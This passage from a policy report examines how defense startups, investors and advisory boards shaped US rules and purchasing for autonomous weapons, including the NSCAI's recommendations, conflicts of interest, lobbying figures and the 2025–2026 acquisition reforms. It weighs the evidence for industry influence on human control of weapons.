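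The commission also proposed that, where feasible and necessary, a weapon should have to pause until a person had reviewed its status and authorized its next actions. An armed drone patrolling a port for two days might need an officer's approval every hour, while the same drone over open ocean might need it once. The proposal is more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it would still give program managers a lot of discretion over what is "feasible" and "necessary". The closest requirement in the 2023 directive is that a weapon stop or get further input from the operator if it cannot finish an attack within its commander's limits.

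The commission rejected a general rule that a person must authorize every step. It thought such a rule was unrealistic and feared that it would push commanders toward unguided weapons that kill more bystanders. That might happen if an unguided bomb were the only alternative, but commanders can often use a precise weapon that needs human approval. The argument is therefore strongest when jamming or the speed of combat makes approval impossible.

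The commission trusted the Pentagon's existing testing procedures. It cited the directive's requirements for senior approval before development and again before fielding, and for new tests after a weapon's operating state changes. It saw little evidence that Russia or China had anything as rigorous. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has since sharply reduced its department-wide testing of major weapons. That makes this part of the commission's argument weaker than it was in 2021.

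The commission gave several reasons for opposing a global ban:

- States had discussed the subject at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. A treaty might be too vague to follow, or might catch weapons that the United States already had.
- Nobody could verify compliance. Inspectors would need to see the code inside weapons at short notice, and states would refuse.
- Russia and China would probably make empty promises, so a ban would mostly restrain countries that obey the law.
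- If allies joined and the United States did not, their forces would find it harder to fight together.

Limits on autonomy would be hard to verify because a drone such as Anduril's Altius can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how its operator uses it. An inspector would learn little from the airframe. Still, states have banned weapons without requiring inspections, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995.

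The commission did not always treat verification as essential. It urged the United States to declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same pledge from Russia and China. It admitted that nobody could verify such pledges, but thought they could still calm a crisis. A defender of the commission could answer that governments have less reason to cheat on a nuclear pledge, since most gain little from letting software launch nuclear missiles, whereas a drone that keeps attacking despite jamming could win battles. This seems partly right, but because the argument rests on incentives, it leaves room for an unverified ban on uses that few armies want.

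Although the commission opposed a ban, it was open to regulating specific types of autonomous weapon if states could verify compliance, and it asked the Pentagon to fund research on verification. It proposed an agreement with Russia and China on the behavior of autonomous military systems, modeled on a 1972 accord that governs encounters between warships. It also suggested "automated escalation tripwires" to prevent machines from widening a conflict without human intervention.

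In a commentary on the report, Just Security said the commission could have examined the danger to civilians in more depth. The same unpredictability that might escalate a war can also kill civilians. The criticism is fair, because the chapter's recommendations are mostly about relations between major powers.

The commission's advice against a ban is much weaker evidence of influence than the ethics principles. The government had opposed a ban before the commission took a view, and the commissioners wrote that they supported "current U.S. policy". The commission had access to Congress and the Pentagon and may have made the government's position harder to abandon, but it did not create that position.

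The commission's nuclear recommendation was similar. It asked for the Pentagon's next Nuclear Posture Review to state what it described as an existing policy of keeping a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 review made that commitment, so the commission may well have helped to get the policy written down.

Toh and Ayoub count more than 100 of the commission's recommendations that became law in 2021. That is impressive for a commission, and makes it quite plausible that it influenced budgets and organization. The count is weak evidence of influence over autonomy, because the commission mostly recommended keeping the existing rules in that area.

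### Schmidt's investments

Schmidt invested in AI companies while he led the commission. The technology news site Fudzilla, summarizing an October 2022 CNBC investigation, reported that five months after his appointment he invested in Beacon, a startup that uses AI in its freight management products. CNBC found no indication that he had broken the law or any ethics rule.

Walter Shaub of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought Schmidt should not have made such investments at all. A person steering government policy on AI, he told CNBC, "really shouldn't also be dipping your hand in the pot". Schmidt's spokesperson replied that "Eric has given full compliance on everything", as quoted in a copy of the CNBC report on Newsio. That doesn't quite answer Shaub's objection, which was about what the chair of such a commission ought to do, because a person can follow every rule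 and still have a conflict of interest.

Schmidt also drew criticism for his work on the Defense Innovation Board. His role in suggesting technologies and suppliers to the Pentagon reportedly worried at least one government ethics official, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. In December 2022, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin about Schmidt's conflicts of interest and reminded Austin that federal law made him responsible for having advisers' interests reviewed (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2022).

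Outsiders cannot easily check how much the investments and the advice overlapped. According to EPIC, a privacy group, Schmidt filed a 38-page disclosure when he joined the commission, far longer than those of his fellow commissioners, and the government withheld all of it from a public records request.

The public evidence suggests that Schmidt's conflict of interest concerned money more than autonomy. He invested in AI startups through his venture firm, Innovation Endeavors, and the commission pushed for more spending on military AI, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes. An investor in AI would benefit from that spending even if every weapon still needed a person's approval. Freight software has no obvious connection to the rules for selecting targets. The investments gave Schmidt a motive to favor rapid adoption, but a chair without them might well have endorsed the same chapter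 on weapons, because the chapter largely defended existing policy.

### From public commissions to private ones

When the commission closed, its leaders continued their work through a nonprofit, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which recommends ways to strengthen American competitiveness in AI and other technologies. Schmidt founded it in October 2021. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became its chief executive, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary and the commission's vice chair, joined its board of advisors. Schmidt and Work presented the nonprofit's first report to journalists in September 2022 (Project for Media and National Security, *AI and National Security Report*, 2022).

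EPIC calls the project a privatized version of the commission and says that a Schmidt family fund pays for it. EPIC also cites a blog post in which the project attributed protective AI regulation to "FOMO", the fear of missing out, and "virtue signaling". That view concerns AI regulation in general, not human control of weapons.

The change of legal form matters more than the blog post because it leaves researchers with fewer records for tracing the organization's influence. The Defense Innovation Board and the commission both came under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires some openness from outside panels that advise the government. A private nonprofit can publish the same recommendations and brief the same officials without meeting those requirements.

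The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ran another private effort, the Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption. Its co-chairs were Mark Esper, who had adopted the AI principles as defense secretary, and Deborah Lee James, a former Air Force secretary. Inside Defense reported that other members included Ellen Lord, a former Pentagon head of acquisition, and Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon head of policy. MeriTalk (2024), a government technology publication, described all the commission's members as former high-level defense officials.

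The Atlantic Council's Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption argued that the United States has an "innovation adoption problem" but no shortage of innovation. Its 2024 final report contained ten recommendations and eight case studies of successful adoption. These dealt with how quickly the Pentagon adopts technology, so any effect on autonomy would be indirect, through faster purchasing. Lofgren, McNamara and Modigliani's *Atlantic Council Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption Interim Report* (2023) notes that one of its three authors took a government job two months before it appeared. All of his contributions predated the move.

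Startups were far more visible on the Atlantic Council's later commission on software-defined warfare. According to the think tank, at least six members came from startups or their investors, including Gundbert Scherf, a co-chief executive of Helsing, Mark Valentine of Skydio, and Trae Stephens of Anduril and Founders Fund. The commission also included the chief executive of Lockheed Martin, an established defense contractor.

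### The boards of 2026

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the Defense Innovation Board to merge with the older Defense Science Board. The U.S. Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for the Defense Department, promised "speed and clarity". By late May the merged board had 33 members, according to RedState's *Hegseth Expands Elite Defense Science Board With Battle-Tested Warriors and Tech Titans* (2026).

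The Defense Policy Board, which dates from 1985, is probably more important for autonomy. It advises the defense secretary, the deputy secretary and the under secretary for policy, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Department of War Establishes New Defense Policy Board*. The under secretary's staff wrote the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09.

Hegseth removed the Defense Policy Board's members in April 2025 and said the department needed "fresh thinking" (NOTUS, *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge*, 2026). He named 15 new members on June 29, 2026 (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer*, 2026), 24 days after President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive.

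Three of the 15 have close links to defense startups. Marc Andreessen's venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in Anduril, Saronic, Skydio and Shield AI. Theo Wold is a senior counselor at Palantir. Blake Masters invests in startups and used to work for Palantir cofounder Peter Thiel. *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry* describes these connections. It appeared in Responsible Statecraft, a publication critical of US military policy.

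The table sorts the members of three government bodies by their main job when appointed, or by a past office if they were best known for it. Some people fit more than one column. Schmidt and Hoffman, for instance, were investors as well as technology executives.

| Body | Startups and investors | Large technology firms | Universities and research institutes | Former officials and officers | Others |
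|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board (2016) | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| NSCAI (2018–2021) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Defense Policy Board (2026) | 3 | None known | None known | At least 5 | Up to 7 |

Having fewer academics may matter as much as having more investors. Researchers in robotics and machine learning helped write the 2019 principles, and the new policy board has no obvious equivalent to them. The boards are not fully comparable, however, because the policy board has a broader remit and would never have had as many engineers as a board for innovation.

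Responsible Statecraft reports that at least eight of the 15 have close ties to the defense industry or foreign governments. It also cites a 2003 analysis that found nine of the board's 30 members had ties to defense contractors. The proportions are not directly comparable, because the newer count includes people who work for foreign governments, but the 2003 analysis shows that conflicts of interest on this board are older than the startups.

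Andreessen and Wold now have formal access to the officials responsible for the directive, while those officials are supposed to be rewriting it. The article calls the appointments a significant victory for people who want less regulation of AI and autonomous weapons, which is premature. Showing influence would require a recommendation from the board on autonomy and evidence that the drafters followed it.

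### Company people in government jobs

Officials have more direct power than advisers. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in September 2025. He oversees the Army's business operations and its strategy for buying equipment, according to Toh and Ayoub. He has said he will give up his remaining Anduril stock and recuse himself from most matters that affect the company's financial interests.

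Recusal works best for decisions about a single company. If the Army had to choose between an Anduril drone and a competitor's, Obadal could leave the decision to somebody else. It is less clear that his promise to recuse himself would cover a proposal to let one soldier supervise thirty drones instead of five, which would help Anduril but also its competitors and perhaps the Army itself. He might also support the change because he believes in it, having spent years at a company where most people do.

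In mid-2025 the Army also commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a special reserve unit, which the Bulletin calls the Executive Innovation Corps. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, and executives from Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI startup. Their job is to help guide the Army's AI strategy and advise soldiers on using AI. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with companies. Toh and Ayoub object that the executives' advice could still lead the Army to use more of their companies' products.

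Sankar's advice could also affect norms without any contract. If he advised a unit to let software rank its targets, the officers might come to regard that as normal, whichever company supplied the software. This is speculative because the advice is not public, but a ban on contract work would not prevent this kind of influence.

People also move from government to defense startups. Christian Brose was staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which helps write the yearly defense policy law, before he became Anduril's chief strategy officer. Someone with that experience can tell a company which officials matter and what language persuades them. Andreessen, a venture investor, advised the second Trump administration on candidates for defense and intelligence posts, according to Toh and Ayoub. If anyone he recommended got a job with authority over autonomous weapons, that advice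 could matter more than his seat on the policy board.

### Lobbying and campaign money

The newer companies spend far less on lobbying than the largest contractors, but the gap is narrowing. Toh and Ayoub report that Palantir spent about twice as much in 2025 as in 2020 and Anduril about three times as much, while spending at Lockheed Martin and RTX fell slightly. The companies compare rather differently when lobbying is measured as a share of their Pentagon revenue.

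| Company | Lobbying in 2025 | Defense revenue, fiscal 2025 | Lobbying per $1,000 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | $4.4 million | $903 million | $4.87 |
| Anduril | $1.7 million | $912 million | $1.86 |
| RTX | $10.6 million | $35 billion | $0.30 |
| Lockheed Martin | $11.7 million | $76 billion | $0.15 |

By this measure, Palantir lobbied more than 30 times as intensively as Lockheed Martin, and Anduril about 12 times. These ratios exaggerate the difference somewhat, because Palantir presumably also lobbies for its large business outside defense, and because any company needs a minimum staff in Washington. But they fit the incentives of companies whose investors have paid for future sales.

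The Bulletin examined a different group, nine AI companies that had recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office or large stakes in companies with such awards. Their defense-related lobbying spending rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Campaign contributions from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024. The Bulletin calls the totals modest compared with those of the five largest contractors. Because the group was not limited to defense startups, the figures show the growing political influence of military AI suppliers in general.

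Some of the campaign money is explicitly meant to limit AI regulation in general. Leading the Future, a political fund that AI companies and their investors set up in August 2025, opposes candidates "looking to slow down AI deployment". Toh and Ayoub report that its backers include Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale, another cofounder of Palantir. A senator who feared the fund's opposition might also hesitate to propose strict limits on autonomous weapons, though there is no documented case of this.

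Large contractors gain influence by spreading the manufacture of major weapons over many congressional districts, so that canceling a program eliminates jobs in all of them. Lobbying totals don't include this influence. Toh and Ayoub suggest that Anduril may be copying the approach. The company, based in California, has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and announced plans for others in Ohio and Rhode Island. A legislator whose district has a drone factory has a reason to support large orders, and perhaps to oppose a rule on human control that would reduce them.

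Lobbying expenditures don't show what a company wanted changed. Lobbying reports in the United States usually name a bill or a broad subject but seldom give the wording a company sought. A company's report on the annual defense bill could look much the same whether it wanted money for drones, a faster contract or a weaker requirement for human approval.

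## Changes in how the Pentagon buys weapons

Defense startups have been more specific in public about how the Pentagon should buy weapons than about how much autonomy those weapons should have. Since 2015 the government has made many of the purchasing changes they wanted. Few of these changes mention human control, but they affect who decides how a weapon works, and at what stage.

### The old route and the new one

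Suppose the Army wants a drone that can find and destroy enemy radar vehicles 100 kilometers away. Under the old process, officers first write a requirement that sets the range, payload and accuracy and, if they think to include it, what the operator must be able to approve or stop. Until 2025, a major requirement then went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, where officials from across the military examined whether the forces needed the equipment. The Army also has to start budgeting about two years before Congress provides the money.

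The Army then invites bids under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard purchasing rules. It judges the bids against criteria fixed in advance, and a losing company can file a protest. The winner develops the drone largely at government expense. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes separate phases for technology development, system development and production, with a major review between phases. Testers compare the drone with the original requirement.

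The new route began with the Defense Innovation Unit, which Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced at Stanford University in 2015. The unit opened less than four miles from Google's headquarters and aimed to sign contracts in months. It uses a procedure called a commercial solutions opening. For the Army's drone, the unit would publish a problem, such as how to destroy radar vehicles while the enemy jams radio links, and companies would answer with short papers, slides or video demonstrations. Officials can judge each proposal on its merits, without a fixed list of criteria, and may choose several.

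The chosen companies then negotiate "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most standard procurement rules. NASA first used such agreements in the 1950s, and Congress let the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, use them in 1989 before extending them to the whole department. The two sides start with what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper" and can negotiate even who owns the data and software.

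If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can order production from the same company without another competition. Congress permitted this in the 2016 NDAA, the annual defense policy law. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lauren Dailey, an Army purchasing officer posted to the unit, found the clause, which is fewer than 150 words long, while reading the act's more than 500 pages. The company must have won the prototype agreement through competition, but a commercial solutions opening counts, so one round of pitches can lead to a production order. This can shorten the valley of death, although a military service still has to find the production money in its budget.

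The fast route avoids the second competition, most protests from losing companies, and much of the accounting that shows whether a price is fair. Directive 3000.09's reviews still apply, because they depend on what the weapon does and not on the type of contract.

Officials can also shorten the development process. GAO describes a "middle tier" in which a prototype must be working in realistic conditions within five years, or production must begin within six months. The production option is intended for fairly mature technology and typically has fewer reviews. The Pentagon can also use it with a standard contract, so a light review process doesn't always come with a fast contract.

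### Ten times the money, and poor records

Pentagon spending through other transaction agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to GAO. Most of the growth came by fiscal 2021, when the total was nearly $17 billion, although that included $3.4 billion the Army committed to developing a COVID-19 vaccine.

GAO's list of the ten vendors that received the most money from these agreements between fiscal 2021 and 2024 includes no defense startups. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon together received $8.2 billion of the $62.9 billion total. Another $24.5 billion went through organizations that manage consortia, which are groups of companies that compete for projects. Some of that money probably reached startups, but the Pentagon's records are too poor to show how much.

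A large contractor can qualify for a prototype agreement by sharing the cost or by giving a significant part of the work to a "nontraditional" company, one that does little or no standard defense contracting. About 94 percent of the money went to agreements with a significant nontraditional participant, but the Pentagon doesn't know how much of it those participants received. The nontraditional category also includes large companies such as Microsoft and AstraZeneca.

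The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many of these agreements it had, what they were worth or which had moved into production. In 2025 GAO examined 48 contracts that the Pentagon had reported as standard production contracts following a prototype agreement, and found that only seven were. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of their request for data. They agreed to GAO's recommendation to track such contracts systematically.

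The public can see even less, because the annual list of agreements goes only to Congress. Outsiders cannot find out how many armed drones have gone from prototype to production this way, let alone what each agreement required of the operator.

Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama, encouraged the agreements in some cases but also saw "a potential for abuse". He told the Bulletin that a poorly written agreement makes it very hard to hold a company accountable for its performance. That risk extends to human control, because if an agreement doesn't specify how an operator can stop an attack, the company can leave out a stop function without breaching it.

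Yet moving straight into production may be less common than its supporters suggest. GAO examined 18 weapon systems and found that officials planned to use the special authority for follow-on production in only two. For ten, they had returned or planned to return to standard contracts, partly because these let them see costs more clearly. The sample covered missiles, artillery and satellites, so drone programs may differ.

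### Palantir against the Army

Palantir sued the Army in 2016 over a plan to pay a contractor to develop new software for an intelligence system that gathers and analyzes battlefield data. Palantir already sold a product that it said could do the job. It relied on the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which requires agencies to look for commercial products before they pay for new ones. The court ruled that the Army had not looked properly and barred it from awarding the contract until it had. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2018.

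Palantir clearly caused this change, since a judge ordered it at the company's request, but the company was enforcing a law that was already 22 years old. Palantir also told investors that the victory was transforming procurement, which is hard to reconcile with its executives' frequent complaint that the same act "may be the most violated law on the books".

The ruling's logic favors companies that already have a finished product, since the military must consider that product before paying for a different design. The Army can still reject software that lacks a necessary control, but only if it knows that it needs that control.

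### Replicator's missed targets

In 2023, Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of drones within two years, mainly for a possible war in the Pacific. The drones were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose in large numbers.

Replicator struggled to meet its targets, and the Wall Street Journal reported a string of test failures in September 2025, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. A commentary in Defense One attributes the trouble to congressional criticism over stalled progress and to the lack of a permanent home or consistent funding. In late 2025 the Pentagon folded the program into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

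Replicator suggests that slow contracting was only part of the problem. A quick agreement can't make immature software work or guarantee next year's budget.

### The reforms of 2025

In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's software programs to use commercial solutions openings and other transaction agreements by default. The following month President Trump extended the preference for such agreements to defense purchases in general.

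The early effects were modest. *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use*, from the market research service GovWin IQ, found mixed results in the second and third quarters of that fiscal year. GovWin IQ's later study, *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026), describes the department's spending through these agreements as steady.

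The law may be one obstacle. *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), a paper from MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the government, notes that the statutes still tie other transaction agreements to research and prototypes, while the administration wants to use them for all kinds of commercial products. Congress could resolve this by widening the authority.

Hegseth also ended the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, which people in the industry often blamed for the valley of death because it set detailed requirements before anyone could buy or build. The services still write requirements, but with less central review.

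In November 2025 he presented an "Acquisition Transformation Strategy" to military leaders and defense executives. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. Acquisition risk is roughly the chance that a purchase turns out late, overpriced or useless. Operational risk is the chance that troops fail or die in war, for instance because they lack equipment.

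The trade makes sense for a cheap reconnaissance drone. If a tenth of the drones break, the Army has wasted some money, but the soldiers who have the rest are better off. The trade works less well for a weapon that chooses its own targets. If its software mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher, the fault that officials accepted as an acquisition risk becomes an operational risk, and much of that risk falls on people outside the military.

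Congress took the same approach, giving purchasing officials portfolios of related programs instead of single programs so that they could move money and change schedules more easily. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, calls the previous year's main reform bills, the SPEED and FoRGED Acts, "transformational", and writes that by July 2026 lawmakers were worried that the Pentagon was not using the flexibility they had given it.

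### A $54.6 billion request and a new command

For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $54.6 billion for DAWG, about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office. The request is nearly 13 times what the federal government committed in fiscal 2025 to the hundred companies on the Silicon Valley Defense Group's list.

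Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, 2026). The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. By August, three of the four congressional defense committees had released their bills, and none included the reconciliation money (McDougal, *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*, 2026). Republicans were working on a smaller package, mainly to replace munitions used in the war with Iran.

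The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for DAWG, which would be more than four times its previous budget. But a startup that hired engineers in expectation of $54.6 billion would be in trouble. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress on drones and other priorities needs steady funding increases, not "one-time infusions of cash alone."

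Outsiders can't tell how much autonomy this money would buy. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who leads the group, declined to describe its programs because all its systems are classified, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026).

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the military. He promised "warfighting acquisition", in which operators and entrepreneurs improve equipment together and units near the front have more say over spending (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Owen West took leave from his post as director of the Defense Innovation Unit to become chief executive of Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command.

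A November 30 memo sets a deadline of October 1, 2027 for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the team must consult Congress about the command's purchasing powers by the end of December and nominate a commander by January 7. If Congress does not pass the legislation needed, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

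The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a similar command in June. Its version would have some authority over testing and limited authority to buy equipment, a committee staffer said in Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The bill would permit the command but not require it, according to the committee's summary. Critics quoted by Responsible Statecraft expect another headquarters to add waste, and the Pentagon has considered cutting its combatant commands from 11 to 8.

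Doctrine may affect norms on autonomy more than purchasing does. Liang reports that the Senate's version would also develop doctrine and organize joint training. A headquarters with those powers could decide how many drones one soldier normally supervises and what that soldier checks before an attack. The same headquarters would be under orders to field drones quickly and might also test them.

### Who asked for the changes

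Most of the industry requests in the table come from the Bulletin's account.

| Change | Startups and investors who asked, and where | Others who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from prototype straight to production (2016 NDAA) | None known | Congress |
| Considering commercial products first | Palantir, in its 2016 suit | Congress and President Clinton, in the 1994 act |
| More use of other transaction agreements | Palantir's Shyam Sankar, in Senate testimony (2023); the Software in Defense Coalition, in a letter to senators (2023); Andreessen Horowitz, in a blog post (2025) | Eric Schmidt, in House testimony (2018) and on the Defense Innovation Board (2019); the Trump administration |
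| Replicator | Anduril, Palantir and others asked for related reforms in a June 2023 letter | Hicks and other officials concerned about China |
| Ending the joint requirements process; the November 2025 strategy | Sankar, in a 2024 essay, and Anduril, in a 7,000-word policy paper, asked for faster buying in general | Hegseth; many members of Congress |
| DAWG's budget | None known | The White House |
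| Autonomous Warfare Command | None known | Hegseth; the Senate Armed Services Committee |

The match is closest for other transaction agreements, because the companies asked for more of this specific type of contract and the government then made it the default for software. The dates weaken the case that the companies caused the agreements' rise. Spending through them had already grown about ninefold by fiscal 2021, two years before Sankar's testimony. Schmidt supported them earlier, while spending was growing, but so did officials inside the Pentagon. Anduril was founded in 2017, so it can't have asked for the 2016 clause.

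The requests may have had more effect in 2025. Sankar's essay appeared three months before Trump took office, and Hegseth's reforms share its emphasis on speed and deregulation. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, told the Bulletin that industry has become influential in national security policy. That seems right in general, but industry's influence on any particular reform is harder to show, because Sankar was repeating complaints that defense secretaries had made since at least 2001.

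In discussing the new command, congressional officials cited Ukraine, which had already created a separate drone force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. Anduril's access is still striking. Its cofounder Palmer Luckey was a guest at Hegseth's September speech, where Hegseth named him, Elon Musk and former House speaker Newt Gingrich co-directors of Project Meridian, which will identify the technologies the military needs for future wars. A supplier will therefore help define the demand for what it sells, before any purchasing rule applies.

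### Where the question of human control comes up

Under the old route, an Army lawyer who read the draft requirement for the radar-hunting drone could ask for a sentence saying the operator must confirm each target. Adding it at that stage would take almost no effort. Bidders would then have to offer a drone with a data link and a screen for confirming targets, and testers would check that both worked.

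Under the new route, a company may arrive with a finished drone that picks its own targets within a search area the operator draws on a map. Officials like it because it keeps working when the enemy jams its radio. If the lawyer then asks for the operator to confirm each target, the company needs a better radio, a bigger battery and perhaps eight months of work. A competitor whose drone already had this feature may have lost in the first round, and there may be no second round. The lawyer can still object, but acting on the objection is more expensive than it would have been before the drone was built.

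The new route also gives officials fewer chances to ask about human control. Under the old one, they could ask when they reviewed the requirement, wrote the call for bids, moved the program from one phase to the next and chose a producer. The new route can reduce these chances to two, when they choose a prototype and when they decide to buy more. Directive 3000.09's senior reviews still apply, but a company that has built its drone with investors' money may have made the main design choices before the first review.

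This argument has limits. The joint requirements process was meant to establish what the forces needed, and it is unclear how often anyone used it to ask about human control. If they rarely did, ending it removed little protection. An official who negotiates a contract from scratch can also include any control feature, including some that would be slow to add to a standard contract. There seems to be no public case of a weapon reaching troops with less human control because of the contract used to buy it.

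Early prototypes can improve human control because they show how operators behave when tired or hurried. Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, said in April 2026 that DAWG's staff were testing "orchestration tools for autonomy" with companies and giving them immediate feedback. If a soldier supervising thirty drones approved every target without looking, a good trial would reveal the problem years before a written requirement would. This benefit depends on testers measuring operators' attention as well as counting hits.

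Another problem with buying quickly from many companies is that each may have its own controls. Marks visited a Special Forces group that was using six to eight different drone systems in an exercise, each requiring different skills. He wants to choose one or two and standardize them across the force. That should reduce mistakes, but it would also make the winning company's design choices the norm for thousands of soldiers, such as whether the software attacks unless the operator objects or waits until the operator agrees.

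### What delay costs

Reformers reply that slow buying also kills people. In Iraq, roadside bombs destroyed lightly protected American vehicles for years. Marine commanders asked for heavily armored trucks in early 2005, but the Pentagon did not order them in large numbers until 2007. Some of the soldiers and Marines who died in the meantime would probably have survived in the armored trucks.

Marks makes a similar case about drones. He said in September 2026 that an enemy can use a $100,000 drone to attack a $2 billion ship, and that the United States is "on the losing end" of that exchange. Trae Stephens of Anduril adds that investment in defense technology can deter unnecessary wars, in which case a delay could lead to many more deaths than a single battle. Stephens's claim is much harder to test, because nobody can count the wars that such investment prevented.

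The armored trucks are strong evidence that delay can kill, but they have little bearing on autonomy. A truck doesn't choose whom to attack, so officials could have bought it years earlier without giving up any check on targeting. The argument is more relevant to a drone that intercepts other drones. Suppose attack drones kill two soldiers a month at poorly defended bases and a new interceptor would save one of the two. If a review delayed the interceptor by six months, six soldiers would die who could have been saved. If the review had a 5 percent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise bring down an airliner with 150 people on board, it would save 7.5 lives on average and be narrowly worth the wait. At a remote base with no civilian flights nearby, the same review would be a mistake.

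Officials may be able to make up the time elsewhere. In one program that GAO studied, the Space Force expected to take five months to choose companies for missile-warning software. Flexible procedures, including oral presentations, cut that by two or three months. If the Army saved as much time on its radar-hunting drone, it could spend two weeks finding out what the operator can see and stop, and still field the drone sooner.

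## The public case the firms make for autonomy

The startups' executives have made their case for faster purchasing in manifestos, books and talks. The two manifestos argue that the United States needs autonomous weapons in large numbers, but barely address what a person must decide before one of them kills. The executives have mostly addressed that question when journalists or legislators raised it.

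### Two manifestos, two books and a talk

In June 2022, Anduril set out its program in *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* (Stephens, 2022), the short version of a long company paper. Stephens complained that established defense companies spend only 1 to 4 percent of revenue on their own research, while major technology companies spend 10 to 20 percent. Stephens wanted companies to develop weapons with their own money, sell them "off the shelf", and "build to mission, not to spec", which means listening to the military and then designing a solution without a detailed government specification.

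Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* (2022) lists the longer paper's recommendations, which include prime contracts for software companies, competitions that reward performance over written proposals, and more caution about demanding rights to a company's data. None of them concerns human control. Stephens's article doesn't mention it either, although a specification is one place where a military lawyer could require it. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, argued for the same program before Congress the next year, saying in *Statement of Brian Schimpf* (2023) that "tinkering" with the purchasing system would not be enough.

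Shyam Sankar of Palantir published "The Defense Reformation", a set of 18 theses in the manner of Martin Luther, in October 2024 and attached it to his *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (Sankar, 2025). Sankar blames most of the military's problems on the Pentagon being the only buyer. He would stop reimbursing contractors' costs for "95% of things", let officials move money within two months instead of two years, and give regional commanders their own budgets so the military services have to compete for their business.

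None of Sankar's theses is about human control. The fifth, "The only requirement is winning", is probably just a slogan against paperwork. Read literally, it would rule out requiring human approval, but Palantir had told a British parliamentary committee 18 months earlier that people should make the final decision to attack. The sixth could have more practical effect. Sankar opposes separating the people who write requirements from the people who deliver the equipment. His model is Hyman Rickover, the admiral who built the Navy's nuclear submarines and wrote many of the safety standards he then enforced. This worked because Rickover cared deeply about safety. A less careful officer with the same powers could approve a drone's targeting software with nobody in a position to object.

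Christian Brose's 2020 book *The Kill Chain* takes its title from the military term for the steps from finding a target to destroying it. In a passage that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes, Brose describes service members juggling a dozen chat windows and copying information by hand from one machine to another, which he calls "slow and prone to human error". This is a good argument for automating clerical work, and an army could accept it without letting a machine decide anything. Brose, by then at Anduril, made a broader case to a House committee in *Opening Statement of Christian Brose* (2024), warning that the companies and factories that supply the military had failed to keep up with rival powers and with cheap robotics.

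Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, wrote *The Technological Republic* (2025) with his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. The book criticizes technology founders for building photo-sharing apps when they could have worked on national defense. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary on X that drew 32 million views (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). According to the German broadcaster DW, Palantir treats AI weapons as inevitable in one of the points and asks only "who will build them and for what purpose". That point does not address how much such a weapon may do without a person, which is a separate and arguably harder question.

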